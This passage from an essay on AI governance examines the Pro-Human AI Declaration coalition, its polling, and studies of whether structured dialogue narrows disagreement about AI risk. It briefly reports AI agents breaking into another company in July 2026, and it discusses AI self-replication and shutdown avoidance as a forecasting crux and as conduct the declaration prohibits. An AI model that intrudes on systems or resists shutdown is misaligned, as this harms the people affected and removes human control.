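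The dialogue also depends on relations that have little to do with AI. It grew out of the trade talks, and the current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the presidents are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. If they quarrel there over chips or tariffs, either could suspend the AI talks in retaliation, and no third party could order them to resume.

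## Building a coalition without the AI companies

Governments respond to pressure, and in the AI dispute the companies can usually apply the most. People who favour a coalition therefore want unions, churches, campaign groups and other civil society organisations to agree among themselves first, and to deal with the companies only once the coalition has enough support to be hard to refuse.

Proponents of leaving the companies out start from unequal power. The companies have the technology, most of the money and most of the information about what their systems can do, and each advantage would affect a vision they helped to write. They can afford to send well-prepared staff to every meeting. A union that wants to know whether a safeguard is technically possible has to ask the companies that would pay for it. The companies would also lose much less than their opponents if the talks failed, since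 development would continue.

AI companies can also play the other parties off against one another. Suppose a company needs the support of any one civil society group to get a bill through parliament. A teachers' union, a church and a safety group each want a concession that would cost the company $20 million. If they negotiate separately, each fears the company will turn to another, so they underbid one another and the company gets support for very little. If they agree to support the bill only together, the company has to grant all three concessions, which would cost it $60 million.

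But the company could then offer the union $30 million to leave the coalition. The union would gain $10 million and the company would save $30 million, while the church and the safety group would get nothing. A coalition therefore needs members who care about each other's demands, or who expect to need each other again.

Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), has a similar strategy. According to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026), she thinks a teachers' union alone can put only limited pressure on lawmakers, but several unions, religious organisations and some political opponents together would make them nervous.

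Some critics also don't want to start from the companies' assumptions. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* rejects the idea that the industry's present course is inevitable. A workshop with the companies would probably begin with how AI should spread, and participants who doubt that it should spread at all would first have to argue for changing the agenda.

### Consultation and open contest

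People who join a consultation to change a decision can end up strengthening it. In 1969, Sherry Arnstein, a former adviser to the US housing department, ranked forms of citizen participation on a ladder with eight rungs. She put consultation fourth from the bottom and called it a form of tokenism, because officials can listen to people and then ignore them. She argued that when those in charge share no power, they can claim to have considered every side while only some sides benefit. An AI company could similarly tell legislators that it had consulted its critics, even if they had opposed the result.

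The geographer Eugene McCann studied this problem in New Century Lexington, a visioning project in Lexington, Kentucky. In the title of his 2001 article, he asks whether such projects are collaborative visioning or "urban planning as therapy". Therapy is also the second-lowest rung on Arnstein's ladder, where organisers try to change participants' attitudes instead of the conditions they complain about.

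New Century Lexington sought consensus on the city's future. McCann saw it as part of a shift in American cities towards policy made by private organisations and public-private partnerships. He argued that the language of inclusion and consensus did not remove existing inequalities, and that business interests still strongly influenced the process.

McCann studied a single project in a city of about 260,000 people and had no similar project without business leaders to compare it with. His study is good evidence that requiring consensus does not make participants equal. It is weaker evidence for boycotting such projects, since residents who boycotted this one would have had even less influence on it.

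The political theorist Chantal Mouffe objects to making consensus the goal of politics. She thinks some conflicts have no rational solution, so every consensus excludes somebody, and calling a consensus neutral hides who won. If the people left out have no legitimate way to fight for their alternative, she expects them to turn to movements that treat opponents as enemies.

Mouffe prefers agonism, from the Greek word for a contest. In agonism, opponents are adversaries who accept each other's right to argue and compete under shared democratic rules, rather than enemies who try to destroy each other. An agonist might want voters to choose between a party that promises to build superintelligence and one that promises to ban it, instead of asking both parties to sign a text about responsible innovation.

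Mouffe also described, with Ernesto Laclau, how groups with very different demands can form a common front if they all see the same opponent as the obstacle. A parent who fears chatbots and an actor who fears digital copies of himself can both blame the AI companies.

Agonism only partly supports the coalition. In Mouffe's theory, adversaries keep their right to take part, which justifies opposing the companies openly but not silencing them. A coalition of left and right also has to set aside its own conflicts, which is what Mouffe dislikes about consensus. Agonism also depends on people being able to contest outcomes later, which an uncontrollable superintelligence would rule out.

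### How the Pro-Human AI Declaration was made

The Future of Life Institute has organised the broadest attempt at a coalition without the AI companies. Its co-founder Max Tegmark invited people to a trial meeting in Manhattan and then to a larger one in New Orleans from 26 to 28 January 2026, which about 90 people attended. According to Nguyen, the attendees didn't know who else would be there until they walked into the room.

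The event page, the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), lists people from the American Civil Liberties Union and the conservative Heritage Foundation. It also lists union staff, clergy, parents who campaign for online safety, supporters of a halt, and Joe Allen of *War Room*, the show hosted by Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

The institute deliberately left out the AI industry. In 2017, by contrast, it had gathered more than 100 technology leaders at Asilomar in California to write 23 optimistic principles for AI research, which Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's Futures Program, told Nguyen that corporate interests tended to dominate such events because of their size and money. The exclusion mainly affected large developers, since the heads of two small firms, Conjecture and Servitium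 AI, are on the New Orleans list.

The coalition met in New Orleans to ratify a declaration written at earlier workshops, according to the institute's press release, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). Weingarten helped draft the declaration but could not attend the meeting. According to Nguyen, 94% of those present approved even the least popular position. Allen was surprised by how quickly they agreed.

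That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the institute chose the guests and proposed the text. Still, many of the guests normally campaign against one another, and they could have refused to sign anything together.

The institute published the declaration on 4 March. The final text has 33 principles under five themes. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports 34, perhaps because the version on the event page lists the principle on honesty about capabilities twice.

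| Theme | Principles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | 7 | Operators can shut powerful systems down; no AI can copy itself or resist shutdown |
| Avoiding concentration of power | 6 | No AI monopolies or government bailouts; broad sharing of the benefits |
| Protecting the human experience | 7 | Tests of chatbots for harm to mental health before release; labels on AI-generated content |
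| Human agency and liberty | 6 | No legal personhood for AI; people control their personal data |
| Responsibility and accountability for AI companies | 7 | Developers are liable for defects; executives face criminal penalties for catastrophic harm |

The signatories include Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. The AFT, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Progressive Democrats of America and the Congress of Christian Leaders signed as organisations. The Future of Life Institute now counts 908 individual signatories and 313 organisations, which range from large unions to one-person businesses and include some duplicates. The ACLU and the Heritage Foundation sent people to New Orleans, but neither is on the list of organisations that the institute published with its poll.

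Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later took charge of Microsoft's consumer AI, also signed the declaration. In November 2025, he announced a Microsoft team to build what he called "humanist superintelligence". He may believe his team can meet the declaration's conditions. The text may also be loose enough for someone to sign it and carry on as before.

### What holds left and right together

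The signatories agree only "with the spirit" of the principles, so any of them can reject a particular principle. The preamble, which warns of a "race to replace" humans, is the Future of Life Institute's own.

Several principles leave out the details on which left and right would disagree. The text calls for the benefits of AI to be "shared broadly" but does not mention taxes, public ownership or welfare payments. It opposes monopolies without proposing to break up any company. It states that AI should not replace family, friendship and faith communities, but leaves each signatory to decide what counts as a family. Someone who wants a new federal regulator and someone who distrusts federal agencies can both support "independent safety standards", because the text does not name a body to write them.

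The principles also never mention discrimination, one of the main harms in the civil rights view of AI safety. Allen recalled the participants agreeing that AI alone should not run lethal weapons, but the final text explicitly rules out only AI control of weapons of mass destruction. It is unclear whether the organisers dropped discrimination and the broader limit on weapons to keep the coalition together.

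Some signatories tried to fill the gaps themselves. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the largest American union federation, added a statement calling for stronger collective bargaining, copyright protection and a role for workers in AI development. It also rejected the idea that AI adoption is inevitable. Project Liberty Institute, which campaigns for people's control over their data, wrote that the provisions on liability and competition still need more detail.

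These gaps resemble the vague goals of the visioning workshops, but the declaration's proposed ban on legal personhood for AI and criminal penalties for executives are fairly specific. Most AI companies would have fought the criminal penalties if they had taken part. The coalition was more precise about what companies must not do than about how people should share wealth and power afterwards.

### The poll

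On 19 and 20 February 2026, between the meeting and the publication, the institute surveyed 1,004 likely US voters online with the firm Tavern Research. Respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements. In the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), the summaries of the pairs read roughly as follows:

| Subject | First statement | Second statement | Chose first / second |
|---|---|---|---|
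| Overall vision | AI serves people, humans stay in charge, society prevents concentrated power, children and privacy have protection, and companies answer for harm | AI moves fast, government avoids heavy rules, safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and markets decide what works | 80% / 10% |
| Human control | People decide what to delegate to AI and can stop it | AI gets more independence, for speed and scale | 77% / 11% |
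| Power | Policy prevents monopolies and spreads the benefits | Concentration is natural, and policy should not punish size | 69% / 16% |
| Relationships | AI should not replace meaningful relationships, and children need extra protection | AI may serve as a tutor, coach or companion if users want | 73% / 15% |
| Accountability | AI builders are responsible for harm, under clear safety standards | Accountability covers only real negligence and fraud, with light oversight | 72% / 15% |

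In a separate question, 69% agreed that superintelligence should be prohibited until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely, and 9% disagreed. On the overall vision, 89% of Harris voters and 73% of Trump voters chose the first statement.

The questions favour the sponsor. The first overall statement combines at least five attractive goals, so someone who cares only about children or privacy has a reason to choose it. As summarised, none of the first statements mentions a drawback, such as slower medical progress or losing ground to China. Some pairs of statements do not conflict. For example, a parent may want both protection for children and an AI tutor.

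Weighting the answers to match the electorate makes them less precise, so the margin of error is 4.7 percentage points, the same as for a simple random sample of only about 435 people. Sampling error cannot explain an eight-to-one result, but different question wording could still change the percentages considerably.

The direction of the results is more trustworthy than their size. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) cites a Quinnipiac University poll from September in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who support stricter limits on AI. Neither poll shows that these voters would accept a particular law or that they want the same future.

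### The Statement on Superintelligence and Team Human

The declaration's principle on superintelligence came almost unchanged from the Statement on Superintelligence, a petition the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. The petition calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that development "will be done safely and controllably". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* soon reported 50,000 signatures. The first signatories included Bannon, Rice, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan.

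The declaration requires a consensus only that superintelligence "can" be built safely. This condition is easier to meet, because scientists who don't trust the actual developers to be careful might still agree that a careful developer could succeed. Neither text defines a scientific consensus or specifies how large a public majority must be.

The statement contains one demand, so people can sign it without agreeing about jobs, children or monopolies. But people who see today's harms as the main problem have less reason to sign it. The declaration gives more groups a reason to join, but it also includes more issues they can disagree about.

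The Team Human campaign asks the general public for support. More than 60 online creators, including the engineer Mark Rober and the science channel Kurzgesagt, launched it on 3 October 2026, according to *AISN #83* from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* calls for a global slowdown through international agreements and invites people to sign. The center plans to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

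Under the plan, governments would first track and guard the specialised chips that frontier AI needs, as they do with nuclear material. The US, China and other major countries would then agree to slow down together, and an international body like the one that inspects nuclear facilities would check that they comply. Team Human also supports the prohibition on superintelligence.

The creators have different reasons for joining. One mentions the AI agents that broke into another company in July, another cites misinformation, and a third cites the environment and the loss of critical thinking. They can all support a slowdown, although only the first reason directly concerns losing control of AI.

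Team Human says its creators have more than 300 million subscribers, but that total counts many people more than once, and someone who watches an engineer's videos does not necessarily support an AI treaty. The campaign also claims that the heads of all four leading AI companies want a slowdown, which overstates its support among the companies, given Musk's later doubts.

### Whether the coalition can last

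Humans First, which signed the declaration, tried to organise left and right together but soon gave up. In March 2026, it gathered dozens of people in a New York church hall. Allen came from the right, while Jeremy Ornstein, one of the organisers, had become known through the Sunrise Movement, a left-wing climate group. A month later, Humans First relaunched as a conservative group supporting an "America First AI policy", led by the Trump ally Amy Kremer.

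Kremer told the Washington Examiner that the joint format was a great idea in theory but that the two sides speak and work too differently (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026). Some Trump allies also suspected that wealthy donors were hiding behind a grassroots campaign. Their suspicion arose because Humans First grew out of a Center for AI Safety project with early funding from Open Philanthropy, which is financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Kremer denied taking any money from Moskovitz.

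Left and right could not share an organisation, but they may still be able to support the same measures. After the split, Humans First still called for rules on AI. On 18 May, it published a letter in which more than 60 Trump supporters, including Bannon, asked the president to have the government examine and approve the most powerful models before their release. Separate organisations can speak to their own voters in their own terms, but they will find it harder to agree on what to give up when a government offers them only half of what they want.

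Another group, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, has kept the broad format, with more than 50 member organisations on four continents. Its founders include people from the Future of Life Institute and Project Liberty. It coordinates policy work and wants to design its own AI systems, create demand for them and cooperate with countries other than the US and China. If this succeeds, customers could switch from the big companies to an alternative, which would give the coalition a much better bargaining position. These are still plans, and the coalition would have to compete with companies that spend many billions of dollars on computing.

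Even a lasting coalition might not share a vision of the future. If governments adopted all 33 principles, the Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America would still want different societies, and people who say "never" to superintelligence would still disagree with those who say "not yet". Supporters can reply that averting a disaster comes first. Javorsky heard this repeatedly in New Orleans, where participants said they would not have "the luxury of debating" their other issues if they failed on AI.

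### Whether the companies will listen

A declaration does not bind those who refused to sign it or companies that were not invited to. In 2023, more than 30,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most advanced systems for at least six months, but the laboratories continued. Elon Musk signed the letter and, as Dawn notes, later founded an AI company.

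The treaty that bans nuclear weapons is a close comparison, and Beatrice Fihn, who led the campaign for it, was at the New Orleans meeting. In 2017, 122 states voted for the treaty. The nuclear-armed states boycotted the talks, and none of the nine has joined since the treaty took effect in 2021. Supporters argue that it makes the weapons less respectable and has persuaded some banks and pension funds not to finance them, but the treaty has not led to the removal of any warheads.

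The usual reply is that pressure can make the companies negotiate. It worked for the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, whose members went on strike against film studios for 118 days in 2023, partly over AI. The studios then agreed to ask actors for consent and to pay them for digital replicas. But the studios needed actors to make films. The AI companies do not depend on churches or parents' groups in the same way, so the coalition's influence has to come mostly from voters and customers.

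There is some evidence that voters' concern had an effect in 2026. According to Eastland, Trump had called fears of an AI disaster a hoax, but he endorsed outside auditors in the White House Accord in late September, amid growing public concern and shortly before the midterm elections. Eastland describes the accord as an attempt to sidestep new government rules. If so, the pressure produced a concession, but the companies and the White House designed it without the coalition.

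The Humans First letter may be another example. Trump's June order on examining models came a few weeks after the letter, which suggests the letter may have had some influence. But compliance with the order was voluntary, and it left out the mandatory approval the letter had requested. The July break-ins by AI agents, which Amodei cited in his call for a slowdown, also make it hard to tell how much any campaign contributed to later changes.

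Pressure can also provoke opposition. In 2025, technology executives and investors put more than $100 million into Leading the Future, a political network that opposes AI regulation, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62*. One of its main backers is Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who later co-wrote the essay on keeping people in control of the future. The Future of Life Institute planned to spend up to $8 million on advertisements in five states, less than a tenth as much.

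Customers may be a better source of influence than advertising. Teachers, for example, affect which AI products schools use, and the AFT could ask them to reject any product that fails the declaration's tests. But the AFT also works with the industry. In July 2025, it announced a $23 million academy to train teachers in AI, with money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

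## Whether structured dialogue narrows the disagreement

Joint visioning can narrow the AI dispute most if the parties misunderstand one another or make different forecasts, because they can correct misunderstandings and examine the reasons for each other's forecasts. It can help least if they understand one another well but want different things.

Two studies of experts suggest that structured dialogue could narrow the disagreement. *Why They Disagree* (2025) used an algorithm to compare what leading optimists and pessimists argued on the Lex Fridman podcast about extinction, jobs and human relationships. They disagreed mainly about causes and predictions, and less about morals. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Some of them might worry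 more if they heard the arguments. But people who already worry have more reason to study the subject, so the survey cannot show whether the knowledge or the concern came first.

Structured dialogue can change participants' opinions without changing their organisations' positions, meaning what those organisations demand or are willing to accept. An employee can return from a workshop with new opinions while the company's position stays the same. Most of the experiments on structured dialogue measured opinions.

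### The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events). The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Critics suspected that the participants had engaged too little with each other's arguments and that the tournament lacked experts who could argue well for AI risk.

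The institute therefore tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and much more discussion. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of extinction below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended or approved them.

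The participants debated for eight weeks on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. A crux was a question about the years up to 2030 whose answer would change someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and concerned participants spent a median of 31.

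By the end of the project, the sceptics' median estimate had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Even the second change had little to do with the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said it was because of how governments and the public had reacted to AI risk. GPT-4 had come out shortly before the project began. No comparison group followed the news without debating, so we can't precisely separate the effect of the news from that of the debate, but the estimates changed little in any case.

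Misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle. In a survey at the end, participants listed the other side's best arguments much as that side listed them itself. The concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The sceptics knew that the concerned participants considered alignment an unsolved technical problem and expected competition to make companies careless. Some participants still complained that the other group misunderstood them, and a deeper kind of understanding may take longer than eight weeks.

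The 22 people were a hard test of dialogue, though, because Rosenberg and colleagues chose them for their strong disagreement, and the sceptics had already kept their low estimates through one tournament. People who have never met a serious opponent could change their estimates more.

Scientists who test their theories against their opponents' theories report more change, though still not much. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars said that they or their opponent had updated their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Few abandoned their original theory, but some learned the conditions under which each theory holds. That may be a more realistic aim for a dialogue than persuading people to switch sides.

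### Why the cruxes explained so little

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and collected forecasts on the most promising ones. If the dispute had been about the next few years, some of these questions should have brought the groups close together. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with two invented people, Alice, who puts the chance of extinction at 1%, and Bob, who puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is about 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't. They disagree only about whether that growth will happen, so their dispute will be almost over in 2030.

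The real participants differed from Alice and Bob. The table gives the median answers to six of the questions. Each median can come from a different person, so the numbers in a row are not always exactly consistent with each other.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of the event | Concerned: risk if it happens / if not | Sceptics: chance of the event | Sceptics: risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
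| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Highly respected alignment researchers change their minds about AI risk | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their minds about AI risk | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Major powers go to war | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Experts expect technology that could cause human extinction | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
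| Governments require tests of AI models before release | 80% | 21% / 21% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The first question asked whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. It was among the best questions for narrowing the disagreement. For the median pair of opponents, the answer would on average reduce the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

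This figure is so small partly for a mathematical reason. A person's estimate today has to equal the average of their estimates in the two possible cases, weighted by how likely each case is:

P(catastrophe) = P(event) × P(catastrophe if the event happens) + P(no event) × P(catastrophe if it does not)

A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% and would raise it to 1% after some alarming discovery cannot consistently give that discovery more than a 10% chance, because 10% of 1% already makes up the whole 0.1%. Anyone confident that the risk is low must also be confident that nothing will change their mind. The 5% is therefore what the participants expected beforehand, and an actual discovery could move the sceptics much more. If the evaluators had found the dangerous abilities, the median sceptic would have raised their risk estimate tenfold, but would still have been far from the concerned group.

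The two groups also wanted different kinds of evidence. The concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment and the judgement of alignment researchers, while the sceptics cared about lethal technology and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. Research that answered one group's questions would therefore often not persuade the other. Required testing, which has many supporters in the wider dispute, did not change either group's median estimate, so the tests a company accepts are unlikely to end the argument about risk by themselves.

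Over longer periods, the groups were much closer. Both thought AI would very probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental tasks by 2100, with median estimates of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

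These dates rested on general beliefs about how the world works. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned participants from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived on their continents. These beliefs are still forecasts in a sense, and evidence could in principle decide between them, but nobody can gather that evidence in an eight-week project. It was therefore too optimistic to assume that discussion would resolve a dispute about forecasts.

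People may be able to agree on policy without agreeing on the forecast. One participant argued that the response should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying is 1% or 25%, because both are far too high. Many other sceptics also described their own estimates as worrying. A facilitator could have asked the 22 people which safeguards they would support, and might have found that they agreed more about safeguards than about probabilities.

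### Whether evidence brings experts closer

Events might change experts' minds even if talking does not. By late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions from its 2022 tournament. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute's review of those outcomes, found that superforecasters and domain experts had both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the domain experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

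Neither group's short-term record is a good reason for the other to defer to it on extinction. The experts were more wrong than the superforecasters about green technology, and the two groups were about equally accurate over all the short-term questions. People who forecast well in the short term also didn't share a particular view of the long-term risks. A simple rule that extended current trends was more accurate than the individual forecasters from both groups.

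The sides may also read the same result differently. In a pilot with the institute, METR (2025) asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how fast AI would progress and how it would affect society under several hypothetical conditions. It asked because people still disagree about what measurements of AI's research abilities imply. If two people draw different conclusions from the same test score, a better test will not reconcile them. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* likewise differ on what benchmark scores imply, although they agree on the scores to expect.

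The Forecasting Research Institute is now surveying a larger panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public over three years. *Introducing LEAP*, which reports the first results, found that the experts expected AI to affect society greatly by 2040 but disagreed widely about how fast and how much. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the panel has since answered the question about 2040 again, for the first time since the summer of 2025. Repeating the question can show whether views converge as evidence comes in. Because the panel is a survey, any convergence would be due to events or discussion elsewhere and would not show that structured dialogue works.

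The events of July 2026 offer a better test than another debate would. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company, the break-in was something like the real-world demonstration the sceptics had asked for, although it isn't the same as an AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute could ask the same 22 people for new estimates. If the sceptics have moved from 0.1% to 1%, as they predicted for the strongest crux, then evidence does change their minds, but slowly. If they haven't moved, their disagreement with the concerned group has less to do with evidence than they believed.

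### The Habermas Machine

Dialogue looks more promising in experiments with the general public. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) report on an AI mediator that most of them built at Google DeepMind. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people will agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions. The system imitates a mediator who speaks with each party privately and then suggests a text to all of them.

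Groups of about five people in Britain spent roughly 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They went through these steps:

1. Each participant privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts. The system holds a simulated election with these rankings, in which every participant counts equally and near-identical drafts do not split the vote.
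4. The participants rank the leading drafts themselves, and the winner goes back to the group.
5. Each participant privately criticises the winner. The system writes revised statements, and the participants rank those too.
6. The participants choose between the original winner and the revised one.

To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups in which one randomly chosen member acted as mediator. These mediators received some training and a bonus for each statement of theirs that the group preferred. Participants preferred the system's statement 56% of the time and the human mediator's 44%. The system wrote longer statements, which tended to get better ratings, but participants still agreed more with its statements after the researchers corrected for length. The system had a modest advantage over amateurs, and the experiment did not include professional mediators.

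Criticism from participants improved the statements. In the three main samples, participants chose the revised statement over the original 64% to 68% of the time. People might prefer any later version after putting work into it, so the researchers ran another test in which some revisions ignored the critiques, and participants ranked those revisions lower.

The researchers also measured whether opinions converged. They scored each group by subtracting the percentage in the minority on an issue from the percentage in the majority, so a group of five that splits four to one scores 60 and a unanimous group scores 100. The average score rose by about eight points. When one person in a group of five joins the majority, the score rises by 40 points, so the average effect is equivalent to one person switching in every five groups. In the first sample, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8%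 to 38.6%.

In another 75 groups, participants read and rated each other's opinions without a group statement, and their views did not converge. This suggests that the search for a common statement produced the convergence in the other groups. But these participants did not discuss anything, so the comparison does not show whether ordinary conversation would have had the same effect. The machine may not have been essential, because views converged similarly when a group preferred the human mediator's statement.

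Participants often endorsed a group statement without feeling that their own view had changed. In 60% of the rounds, they reported no change in their view, and in 30% they said it had moved closer to the group's. Yet in two thirds of the rounds, they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original text did. Tessler and colleagues suggest that some people may endorse a statement because it seems a fair account of the discussion. Such an account is useful for a citizens' assembly, but a fair description of a disagreement between OpenAI and its critics would not settle whether to train the next model.

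The statements took minority opinions into account. These made up 29% of all opinions and had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Even so, the majority grew more often (in 29% to 32% of rounds) than the minority (20% to 26%). Whoever chooses the participants in an AI dialogue therefore influences which way opinions are likely to move.

Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure with a representative sample of 200 British residents, who met online for three one-hour sessions in April and May 2023. On five of nine issues, there was some evidence that opinion moved in the same direction across groups. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit, which most people in Britain had been arguing about for years, did not change.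 AI companies and the campaigners against them are probably more like people arguing about Brexit than people who haven't thought about prisons in a while.

The same team ran the repeat study, and the system also has limits that matter for AI policy. It does not check facts, so if participants share a mistaken forecast, the group statement may repeat it. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* calls the findings statistically sound but argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues concede that people who write to a machine have less chance to build relationships, and opponents who expect to meet again may need relationships more than a well-drafted statement. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* notes that, despite much speculation, researchers have done relatively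 little empirical work on how well language models support deliberation.

*Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) argues that democratic institutions still lack the capacity to govern deliberation that relies on AI. In a dispute about AI companies, someone would have to check that an AI mediator does not favour the company that built it. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that bias in their model caused the shifts in opinion, but they did not ask the assembly what Google should be allowed to do.

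### Deliberative polls on AI

In a deliberative poll, a sample of the public answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and then answers the questionnaire again. A control group that does not deliberate lets researchers separate the effect of the event from that of the news. The method can show what people think after learning about a subject and which way their views moved.

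Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has held several such polls on AI with the public. In one, reported in *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the US and 52 from Colorado met in October 2025 to discuss Colorado's law on AI systems that help make decisions about jobs, health care and housing. The national control group had 273 members and the Colorado control group had 67. Even a perfectly random sample of 52 people has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the Colorado group could reveal only large differences between the state and the country.

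A month later, 503 people in the US and India discussed AI agents at a forum that involved Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. During the deliberation, they became open to riskier uses if the agent protected their privacy or asked for approval before acting. The announcement gives no before-and-after percentages, so it is unclear how many people changed their views.

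This outcome resembles that of the Global AI Dialogues, where citizens accepted a technology on certain conditions. It also suits the companies, which want to sell agents for medical and financial tasks. That doesn't make it wrong, especially as academics and civil society groups checked the briefing materials. But the forum was about how to deploy agents, and a day spent on that question leaves participants little chance to ask whether anyone should build much more capable ones. Meta also worked with the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab on the polls in the lab's *AI Wearables*, in which 300 Americans and 250 Indians discussed privacy and user control.

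Participants may change their minds because of the arguments, the people around them, or both. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) linked surveys to transcripts from a deliberative event with 617 people in 116 groups. When participants expressed support for a proposal, their group tended to move towards it, especially when they justified their support well. Groups did not move more when the arguments were new. This is encouraging for deliberation, since people seem to respond to good reasons. But the finding is a correlation, and the people who spoke in favour may have been expressing a view that their group was already moving towards.

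Some of these changes may not require meeting other people. In a preregistered experiment, 4,088 Americans each discussed policy proposals with one of six leading language models. The participants' views tended to shift in the same direction as views had in earlier deliberative polls on the same 65 proposals. Information and arguments therefore probably account for part of what deliberative polls achieve. AI companies and their organised critics already know most of the arguments, so they have less to gain from hearing them again.

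### Changed opinions and changed positions

The members of the public in these experiments had little to lose by changing their minds about prisons or AI agents at an online event, and they answered to nobody. But a company's delegate who agrees to a limit may cost the company billions, and a campaigner who drops a demand may lose supporters. The forecasters in the 2023 project had only their reputations at stake, and they barely changed their views. The Swedish forest groups had interests to defend, but they never negotiated with one another.

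While Stanford's participants were discussing Colorado's AI law, business groups, unions and civil rights groups were beginning to negotiate over it. According to TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026), Governor Jared Polis had signed the law reluctantly in May 2024, and technology companies said it would force AI developers to leave the state. A task force could not agree on a fix, and two bills failed in 2025 because of disputes about liability. That October, Polis convened a working group that met privately. Five months later, he announced that it had agreed unanimously on a replacement for the law.

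Under the proposal, companies would have to tell people when they use AI for important decisions about them. If a decision went against someone, the company would have 30 days to explain it and AI's role in it. People could correct false data about themselves, but they could demand a human review only as far as this was "commercially reasonable". Only the attorney general could enforce the law, so people could not use it to sue companies themselves. Companies would usually have 90 days to fix a violation before they owed a penalty. Developers and the companies that use their systems would each be liable for their own share of the fault.

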